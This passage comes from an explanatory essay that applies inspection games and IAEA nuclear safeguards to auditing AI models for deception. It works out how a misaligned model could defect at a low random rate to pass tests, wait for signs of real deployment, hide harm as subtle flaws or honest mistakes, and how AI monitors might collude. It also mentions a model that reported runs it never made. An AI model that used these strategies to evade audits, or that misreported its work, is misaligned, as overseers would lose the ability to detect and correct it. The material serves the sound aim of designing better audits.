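Much of that gain comes from seeing whether the inspection has happened. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the two-period game with a version in which both sides must fix their plans at the start. With equal gain and loss, the inspector then chooses either period with equal probability and the would-be violator only breaks even, so any larger penalty would make it comply throughout. A subject that can see the inspection happen never fully complies, however large the penalty, because it can wait until the inspection is over. An auditor who conceals whether an inspection has taken place therefore gets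 more deterrence from the same number of inspections.

Von Stengel also lets the subject violate several times for different rewards, as a state might steal nuclear material in stages, with the last theft completing a bomb. The inspector's best probabilities do not depend on how many violations the subject intends or has already got away with, provided that each penalty is proportional to the reward. This helps auditors, who seldom find out what happened when they were not inspecting. With three periods and one inspection, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4 whether the subject plans one violation or two, although the subject's chance of violating in that period is 1/4 if it plans one and 5/12 if it plans two.

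The inspector's best strategy depends heavily on whether the game ends at the first catch. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a haulier who can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day. The haulier pays a penalty for each dumping the inspector sees, then carries on. With twenty loads, twenty days and a single inspection, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability 1/2 if legal disposal costs half as much as the penalty. If the first catch ended the game, that probability would be 1/21 at the same stakes. A developer that corrects a model after each deception it finds, and keeps using the model, is more like the haulier's inspector than the one in Dresher's game.

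### Noisy tests and the violation hardest to detect

Real inspections also raise false alarms. In nuclear accounting, an inspector compares the amount of material shown in the records with the amount measured. Measurement errors make the two differ even when nobody has taken anything, so the inspector raises an alarm only if the shortfall exceeds some limit. With a lower limit, the inspector catches more thefts but also accuses more honest operators. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, treat the comparison as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the operator has behaved legally.

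Here the operator chooses the alternative hypothesis, which is fixed in an ordinary statistical test. An operator who needs a certain amount of material can take it all at once or a little at a time. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore solve a smaller game inside the main one. The inspector accepts some probability of a false alarm and picks the test most likely to detect theft, while the operator picks the pattern of theft least likely to be detected.

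Suppose there are four periods with independent measurement errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the operator needs $4\sigma$ in total. The inspector will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

| | Operator takes it all in one period | Operator takes a quarter in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector tests each period separately | 96% detected | 37% detected |
| Inspector tests the year's total | 64% detected | 64% detected |

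Testing each period separately works very well against a sudden theft, but a strategic operator would spread the theft out. The inspector's best option is to test the total, because that guarantees a 64% chance of detection whatever the operator chooses. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the best test for any number of periods is to add up all the shortfalls and ignore the intermediate stocktakes.

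The value of $m$ in Bayes' rule should be the probability of missing the violation that this subject would choose. An auditor who tested each period and relied on the 96% detection figure would lower a 20% suspicion of theft to 1% after a clean year. If the operator knew the method, the suspicion should fall only to 14%. Testing the total would lower it to 9%. The corresponding mistake in an AI audit is to measure the detection rate on blatant lies and apply it to a model that could have spread a deception over many small omissions.

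These figures assume that a dishonest operator steals. In the full game, the operator also decides whether to steal, and in equilibrium it steals with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If it were certain to comply, the inspector would never have a reason to raise an alarm, so stealing would be safe.

### Announcing the inspection rate

An inspector can escape this cycle by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it, which is called inspector leadership. In the one-period example, the subject violated 5% of the time when the inspector looked with probability 0.25. If the inspector instead announces a probability of 0.26 and commits to it, the subject knows the rate won't drop, so it does better by complying and never violates.

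This promise is hard to keep because the inspector would rather not spend resources inspecting subjects that are certain to comply. Maschler and von Stengel describe using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide when to inspect, with a probability the subject can verify. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes another remedy from economics, in which a supervisor with separate rewards does the monitoring. This can restore the commitment, but the supervisor and the subject may then collude. Developers who use one AI model to audit another need to consider that risk.

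An announced test can deter theft even if it is unreliable. If the inspector in the nuclear example tests the year's total but sets the limit so high that a false alarm occurs only once in about 440 years of inspection, the test detects just 20% of thefts. That is enough to deter a would-be thief whose penalty is four times the gain, even if a false alarm hurts an honest operator twice as much as a theft would benefit it. Avenhaus shows that the inspector should announce the lowest false alarm probability that makes compliance worthwhile, since false alarms hurt both sides. Because the test misses 80% of thefts, a clean result would be nearly useless for ruling out an operator that steals regardless of the test, but the operator in this example is deterred from stealing.

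Leadership, in which the inspector announces its plan, gives less reassurance when inspections can run out. Von Stengel proves that the subject then complies as long as any inspections remain, and afterwards violates whenever it can. In the game with two periods and one inspection, the subject always complies in the first period. If the inspector uses the inspection in that period, which happens with probability 1/3, the subject violates in the second. The inspector never catches a violation, so every record is clean, even though a third of would-be violators commit one. A clean record is strong evidence about conduct only for periods in which the subject still thought an inspection was possible.

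### Penalties, motives and copies of a model

An auditor of an AI model can choose $q$ and try to measure $d$, but $g$ and $L$ depend on the model, and it isn't obvious what they are or whether the model has anything that corresponds to them.

During training, a penalty is a lower reward, and the training process shifts the model towards behaviour that earned more reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* uses penalties of this kind. They can work even if the model doesn't fear punishment, but their effect on each kind of behaviour depends on how often the auditor catches it. With $g=1$ and $L=4$, training discourages a violation that auditors catch 30% of the time and, on average, rewards one that they catch 10% of the time. The model may therefore learn to comply where audits are good and violate where they are poor, without reasoning about inspection.

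After training, detection carries a penalty only if the model expects a consequence, such as retraining or withdrawal, and acts to avoid it. If a model doesn't care about detection, $L$ is zero and the threshold becomes $1/d$, which is more than 1 whenever detection is imperfect, so no amount of inspection would deter it. It would deceive people during the audit as readily as elsewhere, and the auditors would have a fair chance of noticing. A model that wants to be released so that it can pursue some aim afterwards has little to gain by deceiving anyone during a test and a great deal to lose. With $g=0.01$ and $L=4$, an inspection probability of 0.3% is enough to deter it. A clean audit therefore does more to rule out deceptive models that are indifferent to detection than those that care most about avoiding it.

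The inspection rate can also differ between testing and use. Auditors may grade every test transcript, while the developer reviews perhaps 2% of real sessions. A model with a threshold of 0.25 would comply during testing and violate in real use if it could tell the two apart. If it was unsure which setting it was in, it would have to weigh both rates.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) proposes a game in which an AI agent chooses its policy knowing that a monitor will examine everything it does. In the equilibrium the paper aims for, the monitor reliably detects any gain from cheating, even in situations that never arise when both sides play as expected, so the agent has no incentive to deceive. Such a monitor would have a miss probability of zero, and the auditor would hardly need a theory of deterrence. With a weaker monitor, the agent's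 incentive again depends on $g$ and $L$.

An AI system is deterred by the risk of detection it perceives, which may differ from the real risk. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models a population of AI agents that respond to this perceived risk. Defenders can raise it by planting honeytokens, false database records that alert them when an intruder uses one. The paper quotes Joshua Gans, who argues that the mere possibility of honeytokens "will make AI agents more cautious if they fear getting caught". Nobody can assume that they do fear it. The paper's model also treats the perceived risk as a known constant, whereas an auditor would have to find out what a particular system believes.

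A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. Suppose monitoring catches 0.8% of violations. A copy that considers only its own session will violate, because its risk of being caught is far below the 20% needed to deter it. But if a thousand copies violate once each, the chance that the monitor catches at least one is 99.97%, and the developer may then withdraw them all. Copies that acted as a single player would therefore have to violate very rarely or not at all, and a few hundred clean trials cannot rule out very rare violations. Copies are likely to make similar choices in similar circumstances because they share parameters, but this doesn't ensure that any copy cares what happens to the others.

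Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with motives. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that, for a single state, fixing a detection probability is equivalent to assuming what that state would gain and lose by cheating. This equivalence fails for several states with different incentives, but IAEA administrators wanted to fix a detection probability anyway. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". A rule that required the same detection probability for every AI model would face the same objection, because a probability that deters one model may leave another with good reason to deceive.

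## Allowing for what the subject can tell about the test

Random inspection deters a subject that cannot tell when the inspector is looking. An audit before release is more predictable because all the tests come before real use, so its value depends on whether the model can tell tests from real use. Kovařík and colleagues work through this problem with their hypothetical coding assistant, which the company releases only after 1,000 clean tests and then uses 10,000 times. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one would rather write code with a vulnerability once the code is for real use.

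A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 1 in 23,000 if a misaligned assistant would defect at a fixed rate of 1%. If a misaligned assistant would recognise every test, the probability stays at 50%. The expected damage differs even more. A fixed-rate defector would write about 100 vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses, but there is only about a 1 in 23,000 chance that the assistant is one, so the company should expect about 0.004 vulnerable programs. A misaligned assistant that recognises every test would make all 10,000 programs vulnerable, and the chance of that is still 50%, so the company should expect 5,000.

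### A model that cannot tell tests from use

Even if the company makes its tests look exactly like real use, the assistant must also have no memory of earlier tasks, since an assistant that remembered 1,000 of them would know that the tests were over. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as forgetting information one held before. In a special case called absentmindedness, the decision-maker can't tell whether it has already been in the same situation. Developers can impose this on software by running many copies at once, or by resetting a model to the same state before each task. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) built the game on this idea in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, and Kovařík's group adapted it.

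A model in this position, with no memory of earlier tasks, cannot plan to comply 1,000 times and then defect. It can only choose a probability $p$ of defecting, which applies to every task. If $p$ is 0, the company releases the model but it never defects, and if $p$ is 1, it fails the first test. Its best choice lies in between. The model needs to randomise because it lacks memory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a lone decision-maker with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising.

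Suppose the model gains 1 from each defection in use, and nothing from complying in use or from not being released. With $N$ tests and $D$ uses, its expected gain is

$$(1-p)^N\times D\,p.$$

The first factor is the chance that the system passes every test, and the second is the expected number of defections if it passes. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1-p=Np$, so the system's best choice is $p=1/(N+1)$. The number of uses doesn't affect the best choice because it multiplies the gain from every choice equally.

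With 1,000 tests, a model that is an ideal strategist would defect once in 1,001 tasks on average. It would pass with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or 36.8%, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to $0.368/(1+0.368)$, or 26.9%. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that leading models can act at very low rates, even rates they have to work out themselves, if the prompt contains something random to base the choice on.

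More tests barely change the company's belief, but they greatly reduce the damage:

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Defections in 10,000 uses by a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6% | 27.8% | 909 |
| 100 | 37.0% | 27.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 26.9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 26.9% | 1 |

The model defects less often when the audit is longer, which keeps its expected number of defections during the tests at about one. As $N$ grows, the chance that it doesn't defect in any test approaches $1/e$, or 36.8%, so the probability of misalignment after a clean record stays near 27%. But the model has to keep the same low rate after release, so its expected number of defections in use is $D/(N+1)$, or roughly the number of uses divided by the number of tests.

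Without any tests, a misaligned model would defect every time, and the company would expect 5,000 vulnerable programs. After 1,000 clean tests, it should expect 2.7. The company's belief that the model is misaligned falls by a little less than half, while the expected harm falls by a factor of more than 1,800. Most of the reduction in harm comes from how the tests change the behaviour of misaligned models that pass.

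Monitoring the assistant after release can make a clean audit weaker evidence about its disposition and still make the release safer. The figures so far assume that the company keeps using the assistant whatever it does after release. If the company instead notices the first defection in use and withdraws the assistant at once, a misaligned model can defect only once, and its best rate of defection falls to about 1 in 4,200. At that rate it passes the tests 79% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only to 44%. But the expected number of defections after a clean record is 0.4, down from 2.7 when the company keeps using the assistant.

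### What the model gains from complying

The 27% figure depends on the assumption that a misaligned model doesn't care whether it complies in use or never gets released. Let $u$ now be its payoff each time it complies in use. It is positive if the model values being in use for its own sake, and negative if ordinary helpful work sets back its aims. The expected gain becomes

$$(1-p)^N\times D\,[\,p+(1-p)\,u\,],$$

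and the best probability of defecting is

$$p=1-\frac{1}{1-u}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1},$$

or zero if this expression is negative. For 1,000 tests, the results are as follows.

| Payoff from complying, $u$ | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Defections in 10,000 uses by a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 13.5% | 11.9% | 20 |
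| 0 | 36.8% | 26.9% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 60.7% | 37.8% | 5 |
| 1/1001 or more | 100% | 50% | 0 |

At $u=-0.01$, the model loses only a hundredth as much by complying once as it gains by defecting once. But it has to defect in about 1% of uses to break even, and a model that defects that often almost always fails at least one of 1,000 tests. It takes that risk because being released and defecting less often would be worse for it than being rejected. At $u=1/1001$, the model gains very little each time it complies, but over 10,000 uses the gains add up to about 10. The model does best by never defecting, in the tests or in use, which guarantees those gains.

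Over this tiny range of payoffs, the probability of misalignment after the same clean record varies from about 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 2. No auditor can measure an AI model's payoffs to within a thousandth of the value of one defection, so the 27% is a poor estimate to use in a real audit.

The table also shows why a probability of misalignment is not enough to guide a decision. The probability stays at 50% both for a model that recognises every test, which would defect 10,000 times, and for one that can't recognise any and has $u$ above the threshold, which would not defect at all. The second model behaves well only while it can't tell tests from use. If the company later gives it work that could not possibly be a test, it will defect whenever it can.

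The effect of more tests depends on the sign of $u$. When $u$ is −0.01, going from 100 tests to 1,000 lowers the probability of misalignment after a clean record from 12% to almost nothing. When $u$ is 0.001, the same change raises that probability from 29% to 50%, while a misaligned model's defections in use fall from 89 to zero. The extra tests deter this model from defecting, which makes it harder to distinguish from an aligned one.

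An auditor who is unsure about $u$ has to average over its possible values. Suppose the 50% probability of misalignment is split evenly between models with $u$ at −0.01, 0 and 0.001. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of misalignment falls to 31%. The third kind, which would never defect under these conditions, accounts for 23 percentage points of that, the second for 8 and the first for almost none. The company should therefore expect fewer than one defection in 10,000 uses.

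### Screening and disciplining

Chen and colleagues call it screening when tests keep misaligned models from being released, and disciplining when tests make released ones behave better. Their main analysis assumes that a misaligned model would rather not be released than be released and always comply, which makes $u$ negative. They prove that a strict rule that rejects a model after one defection then screens out nearly every misaligned model if there are enough tests. The model's probability of complying never exceeds $1/(1-u)$, which is less than 1, so it defects at some minimum rate that a long enough series of tests will expose. For positive $u$, they show that enough tests discipline the model perfectly. Neither effect is complete when $u$ is exactly zero, because that is the boundary between the two results.

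A developer might also prefer a lenient rule. The model with $u=-0.01$ still gains from release if it complies in slightly less than 99% of uses. If a secure program is worth more to the developer than a hundredth of what a vulnerable one costs, the developer profits from a misaligned assistant that behaves this well. With many tests, the developer can set the pass mark just below 99%. A misaligned model will comply slightly more often than that and almost always pass, though it would almost always fail under the strict rule. A pass under the lenient rule is therefore almost no evidence of the model's disposition, but the developer does learn from it roughly how the model will behave.

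The lenient rule works only if the company can commit to it. The company would profit from releasing a misaligned assistant that behaves this well, so it would be tempted to release one that had just missed the pass mark. A model that expected this would have no reason to comply. The strict rule needs no such commitment if no misaligned model would behave well enough to be worth releasing, because the company would then not want to release one that had defected.

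Chen and colleagues also consider a model with perfect recall. The company can still keep it uncertain about whether a task is a test by drawing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability. A misaligned model that dislikes complying will then defect on the first task, and the company will catch it unless it drew zero, which happens once in 1,001 draws. But a company that draws zero has to release a model it has never tested, and if it would refuse, the scheme fails. Whenever a misaligned model would be sure to defect on the next task, a company that isn't already confident the model is aligned will back out of releasing it. They prove that without a binding commitment, testing a model with perfect recall never leaves the company better off than deciding from its prior belief alone. The company doesn't need that commitment if the model's recall is imperfect.

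### Clues that a task is real

Tests that look exactly like real use are hard to make. Chen and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which most tasks give no sign of whether they are tests, but some contain a clue that settles it. A misaligned model complies when a clue reveals a test and defects when a clue reveals real use. Its behaviour without a clue depends on whether clues are more common in tests or in real use.

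Suppose a share $r$ of real uses contains a clue that they are real, and no test contains such a clue. The model can pass every test by complying until it sees a clue. If its payoff from complying is zero, waiting for a clue is its best strategy in an audit of $N$ tests once $r$ reaches $1/(N+1)$, or one use in 1,001 for 1,000 tests. If 1% of real uses contain a clue, the model is certain to pass and then defects in 100 of its 10,000 real uses. The clean record leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%, and a million further tests would change neither that probability nor the number of defections.

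In this version, a misaligned model defects in a fraction $1/(N+1)$ of uses or a fraction $r$, whichever is larger. When $r$ is 1%, extra tests reduce the damage only up to the 99th. They also make a clean record weaker evidence. A clean record of 50 tests lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 38%, because the model still sometimes defects without a clue. With 99 tests, defecting without a clue is too risky, so the model relies entirely on clues and a clean record leaves the probability at 50%.

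Clues can also let a misaligned model pass tests it would otherwise fail. With $u=-0.01$, the model almost never passes 1,000 tests that look just like real use. If 1.1% of uses contain a clue, it always passes, because the defections it can safely commit later make up for what it loses by complying the rest of the time.

Clues in the tests weaken the audit much less. Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests but never recognises real use. It complies in the tests it recognises and defects more often elsewhere, about once in 100 tasks. It still defects about once on average over the whole audit, so its chance of passing is still 36.8%. In effect, the company has run 100 tests instead of 1,000. This table compares the cases for $u=0$ and 1,000 tests.

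| What the model recognises | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Defections in 10,000 uses by a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% | 26.9% | 10 |
| 90% of tests, no uses | 36.8% | 26.9% | 100 |
| No tests, 1% of uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The essay *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a misaligned model can pass every test without recognising any of them. It needs only occasional deployment awareness, meaning confident recognition that it is not being tested, because it can behave well by default and defect only when it is sure. Evaluation awareness alone is less useful to such a model, because any test it fails to recognise may expose it. An auditor who measures only how often a model recognises tests could therefore find a reassuringly low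 rate in a misaligned model that passes every test.

One reader of the essay objected that the line between testing and use is blurring, since developers monitor models after release and may retrain them on what they find. A model might also defect in a kind of deployment that nobody thought to check. The essay accepts much of this, and says that a strategic model would consider whether an action could backfire and how much it would gain otherwise. On that view, relevant clues include any sign that nobody will review the task, such as a customer's request that the developer keep no logs.

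A developer can respond by putting the same signs into its tests. Suppose a sign appears in 1% of uses, and the developer gives each test a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing it too. The sign no longer proves that a task is real. A misaligned model still defects almost every time it sees the sign, but now passes only 37% of the time, so a clean record again lowers the probability of misalignment, to 27%. Running more tests also becomes useful again. With 10,000 of them, the model defects in about 10 uses instead of 100. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for models that would rather not be released than always comply. If every sign the model might see in use also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test, enough tests will screen out nearly all misaligned models, even if the signs are much more common in use.

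### Harm the evaluator cannot recognise

All these calculations assume that the company notices every defection during the tests. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third action, pretending, in which the model serves its own aims as well as it can without any risk of detection. A coding assistant might leave a weakness so subtle that reviewers miss it or mistake it for an ordinary error. A misaligned model gains less from pretending than from open defection but more than from honest compliance, so it never complies honestly.

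The earlier formula still applies, with the payoff from pretending in place of $u$. With 1,000 tests, the model never defects openly if pretending is worth at least 1/1001 of an open defection. It then passes every test, the probability of misalignment stays at 50%, and a misaligned model does some harm in each of its 10,000 uses. If pretending is worth a tenth of an open defection, the model gains the equivalent of 1,000 open defections. Without pretending, it could expect at most 3.7, allowing for the risk of failing the audit. More tests make pretending relatively more attractive, so only a better way of recognising harm will help.

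*Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper on delegating decisions to an AI system of unknown alignment, starts from a similar difficulty. Its misaligned system may send false reports, but only ones that will not expose it. The paper studies how to limit the harm from trusting the system by restricting its information and discretion, rather than how to detect misalignment by testing.

A misaligned assistant can also hide deliberate defections among honest mistakes. Suppose an aligned assistant accidentally writes insecure code once in 1,000 tasks. It would pass 1,000 tests without a failure only 37% of the time, so a company that required a spotless record would reject most aligned assistants. If the company allows up to three failures, an aligned assistant passes 98% of the time. If a misaligned assistant makes the same mistakes and complying is worth nothing to it, its best strategy is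 to defect deliberately in about 2.5 of every 1,000 tasks, and it then passes 54% of the time. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment only to 35%, and a misaligned assistant deliberately writes about 25 vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses instead of 10.

### How far the game applies to real audits

Kovařík and colleagues present their models as basic illustrations and warn against treating a result about a model as a result about the world. Their example is the conclusion that enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned AI arbitrarily small. This follows when the AI cannot tell tests from real use and the company recognises every defection. It fails if the AI can sometimes be sure it is in real use, or can do harm that nobody notices.

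The game also assumes that the model knows how many tests there are and what happens if it fails one, and that it finds the best response. Simple versions can be solved with a line or two of calculus, but more realistic ones may be much harder. Tewolde and colleagues built a set of 61 decision problems with imperfect recall, some of them about testing AI agents in simulation. Finding the best strategy is computationally hard in general, and a popular commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. Faster methods guarantee only a strategy that no small change would improve. An auditor therefore may not be able to calculate what an ideal deceiver would do in a realistic audit, and a real model may do something else.

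The approach also suits some tasks better than others. Chen and colleagues note that the developer must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the result, and that the task must matter to the model only when it is real. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but a long commercial project is harder to check and to simulate, and they suggest that the most valuable work may often be like this.

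## Choosing what to inspect and when, as nuclear inspectors do

To calculate what an ideal deceiver would do, an auditor needs to know its payoffs and beliefs, which nobody can measure precisely in an AI model. The IAEA has the same difficulty with states, but it can plan inspections without knowing what a state wants. Its analysts list the plausible technical routes by which a state could get enough material for a bomb. One route starts with declared spent fuel, continues with secret reprocessing at a known plant, and ends with conversion to plutonium metal at a hidden site. This analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take any of the routes (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The agency then sets a target probability for its inspections to detect activity along these routes.

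An AI auditor could start the same way, by listing the ways a capable model could do serious harm through deception, whether or not anyone suspects that it would. A coding agent, for example, might insert a security flaw, falsify the test report and then persuade a reviewer to approve the program. Auditors can then state which of these ways a clean result covers and how likely they were to notice if the model had used each one.

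### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA uses three parameters to quantify what a clean inspection shows. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. A timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use) and its detection. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion of a given size if it has happened, or one minus the miss probability.

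| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | same as plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

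The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition. In that edition, the IAEA allowed longer goals for states it had found to have no undeclared material. It now decides state by state how often to check. A one-month goal means about twelve visits a year, but a state that diverted plutonium metal just after a visit could finish its bomb components weeks before the next visit.

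Critics also dispute the quantities. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If the critics are right, an inspection could meet its target and still have a poor chance of detecting the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

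For an AI audit, the counterpart of a significant quantity is the least deception that could do serious harm. A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of nuclear material, but a model may need only a single false statement or hidden flaw in a program to do such harm. The counterpart of conversion time is the delay between the deception and irreversible harm. A monthly review would come too late if a model leaks a password, which may leave only seconds to respond, but it might be soon enough if a model is slowly distorting a research project.

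### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium according to the operator's records. To take 8 kg, the operator would have to empty at least five of them. Inspectors want to check enough containers to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one.

Let $N$ be the number of items, $r$ the smallest number the operator would have to falsify, and $\beta$ the miss probability the inspectors will accept. A random sample of $n$ items leaves out any particular item with probability $1-n/N$. If the falsified items are treated as independent, the sample leaves out all of them with probability $(1-n/N)^r$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving gives the IAEA's formula:

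$$n=N\left(1-\beta^{1/r}\right).$$

Here $n=100\,(1-0.1^{1/5})=36.9$, which the inspectors round up to 37. The formula is a slight approximation because each check leaves fewer containers to choose from. The exact miss probability for 37 containers is 9.3%.

The IAEA commonly uses three levels of detection probability. This table gives the sample size each one requires here and how far a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion that the operator had taken the plutonium, assuming no false alarms.

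| Level | Detection probability | Containers to check | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5 | 16.7% |
| Medium | 50% | 13 | 11.1% |
| High | 90% | 37 | 2.4% |

The answer depends heavily on $r$. If 1 kg of plutonium were enough for a bomb, as the critics' factor of eight implies, the operator would need to empty only one container. The inspectors would then have to check 90 of the 100 to have a 90% chance of finding it, and their sample of 37 would include it only 37% of the time.

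The formula uses the smallest possible $r$ because a strategic operator would falsify as few containers as possible, to make a random sample less likely to include one. But an empty container is easy to recognise, so the operator could instead take a little from each of many containers. This makes the sample more likely to include a falsified container, but the shortfall in each is harder to measure. The IAEA therefore plans for gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing, partial defects, where some fraction is missing, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing.

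| How the operator takes 8 kg | Containers falsified | Containers to check | What the measurement must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the plutonium in each | 5 | 37 | an empty container |
| Half of it | 10 | 21 | a 50% shortfall |
| A tenth of it | 50 | 5 | a 10% shortfall |

One sample can cover all these strategies. The inspectors pick 37 containers at random and measure 5 with their most precise method, 16 with a method that reveals a 50% shortfall, and 16 with a crude method that only distinguishes full from empty. A method that reveals a small shortfall also reveals a large one, so 21 containers get a check that would show if they were half empty. Whichever strategy the operator chooses, the inspectors have at least a 90% chance of noticing, as long as every method works perfectly within its range. If their instruments detected an empty container only 80% of the time, the chance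 of missing all five when five containers are empty would rise from 9% to 17%.

An AI developer can apply the same formula to records of a model's past actions. Suppose a coding agent has completed 10,000 sessions and could sabotage the project only by acting badly in at least 20 of them. Reviewing 1,088 sessions at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one of the bad ones. If one session is enough for sabotage, the developer has to review 9,000 for the same chance. The quality of the review also matters more in that case, because a reviewer who recognises sabotage one time in five would miss a single bad session 80% of the time, even after reading all 10,000.

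The formula is much less useful for simulated tests. An empty container stays empty when an inspector chooses it, but a model that would deceive people in real use may behave honestly in every simulation, leaving no bad session for a random sample to find.

### Declaring before sampling

The inspectors know what each container should hold because the state has already declared it. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, the state first sends the IAEA a report on that material. It then reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and lists every batch whenever an operator takes inventory. Inspectors draw their random sample from this declared inventory.

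The operator has to declare its inventory before the inspectors choose which containers to measure, so a dishonest operator must commit to a false record while any container could still be chosen. If the operator knew in advance which 37 containers the inspectors would measure, it could empty five of the other 63 and be certain to pass. If it could complete its records after the inspection, it could write off the missing plutonium as waste.

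At some fuel plants, the operator sends data on receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. The operator therefore commits to its figures before it knows whether inspectors will check them.

Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what inspectors have learned, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Some seals electronically record each opening, while others have unique markings that make a replacement detectable. Inspectors must also examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could cut a hole in the back of the container and leave the seal intact. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since it may have broken by accident, so inspectors measure the material again to find out.

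A clean inspection soon goes out of date if inspectors lose access. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran since June 2025. Even at 20% enrichment, the minimum for highly enriched uranium, that is more than three significant quantities. Earlier inspections are still evidence of where the uranium was then, but much weaker evidence of its current location.

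In an AI audit, the counterpart of a declaration could be an agent's own account of its work. Suppose an agent reports the results of 200 experiments and would have to fabricate at least ten to change the conclusion. After the agent submits its report and files, a reviewer can rerun 42 experiments chosen at random. A reviewer who can recognise a fabricated result then has a 90% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the agent doesn't know the choice in advance and can't edit its files afterwards. This kind of check could have exposed the model in Anthropic's audit that described the results of runs it had never made.

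Developers can make declarations too by telling an outside auditor which versions of a model they have trained and where they use each one. The auditor can then seal the tested version by recording its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the auditor checks the hash later and it matches, the developer is still using the same version.

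This identifies a model more reliably than a metal seal identifies a container, but it gives less assurance about what happens afterward. Plutonium stays in its sealed container, but an unchanged model may behave differently when it gets new instructions, tools or memories, so its old test results may no longer apply.

### Arriving without warning

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also carry out some routine inspections without notice. At fuel fabrication plants it combines short notice with randomly chosen dates, so the operator can't wait until the inspections are used up, as the violator in Dresher's game could.

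Short-notice inspections work because concealment takes time. An operator that has taken fuel from one plant might borrow some from another for the day of the inspection, so that inspectors count the same fuel twice. It may be able to do this with a week's warning but not with two hours'. The IAEA can also prevent this by inspecting both plants at once.

The value of a surprise visit depends on how long evidence stays visible. Suppose a plant's misuse leaves evidence for ten days, and inspectors make twelve visits a year on random dates. The chance that at least one visit falls within those ten days is $1-(1-10/365)^{12}$, or 28%. If the evidence lasted 60 days, the chance would be 88%. But if visits were announced a week ahead and the operator could remove all the evidence in that time, inspectors would find nothing in either case.

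An AI model doesn't need even two hours to prepare for a test. A dishonest plant operator has already taken the material by the time inspectors arrive, but a model may not have deceived anyone yet when a test starts, and it can behave well as soon as it recognises the test. Starting a test without warning therefore achieves little unless the model also fails to recognise it. A random review of real sessions after they have finished is closer to a surprise inspection, because the model can no longer change what it did.

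Short notice can still be useful against a developer. If an outside auditor asks to test whatever version the company's staff are using that day, the company has less time to prepare a specially well-behaved version than if the auditor had booked a month ahead. The auditor can also ask for a copy to test later, without arranging another visit.

### What the declaration leaves out

Sampling can show whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. If a state has declared 100 containers and hidden another 20, inspectors could measure all 100 perfectly and learn nothing about the 20.

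Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, split evenly between diverting declared plutonium and making more at a hidden site. If an inspection with a 90% chance of detecting diversion finds nothing, the chance that the state is cheating falls to 12.1%. Checking every declared container and finding nothing would lower it only to 11.1%, because none of those checks could reveal the hidden site.

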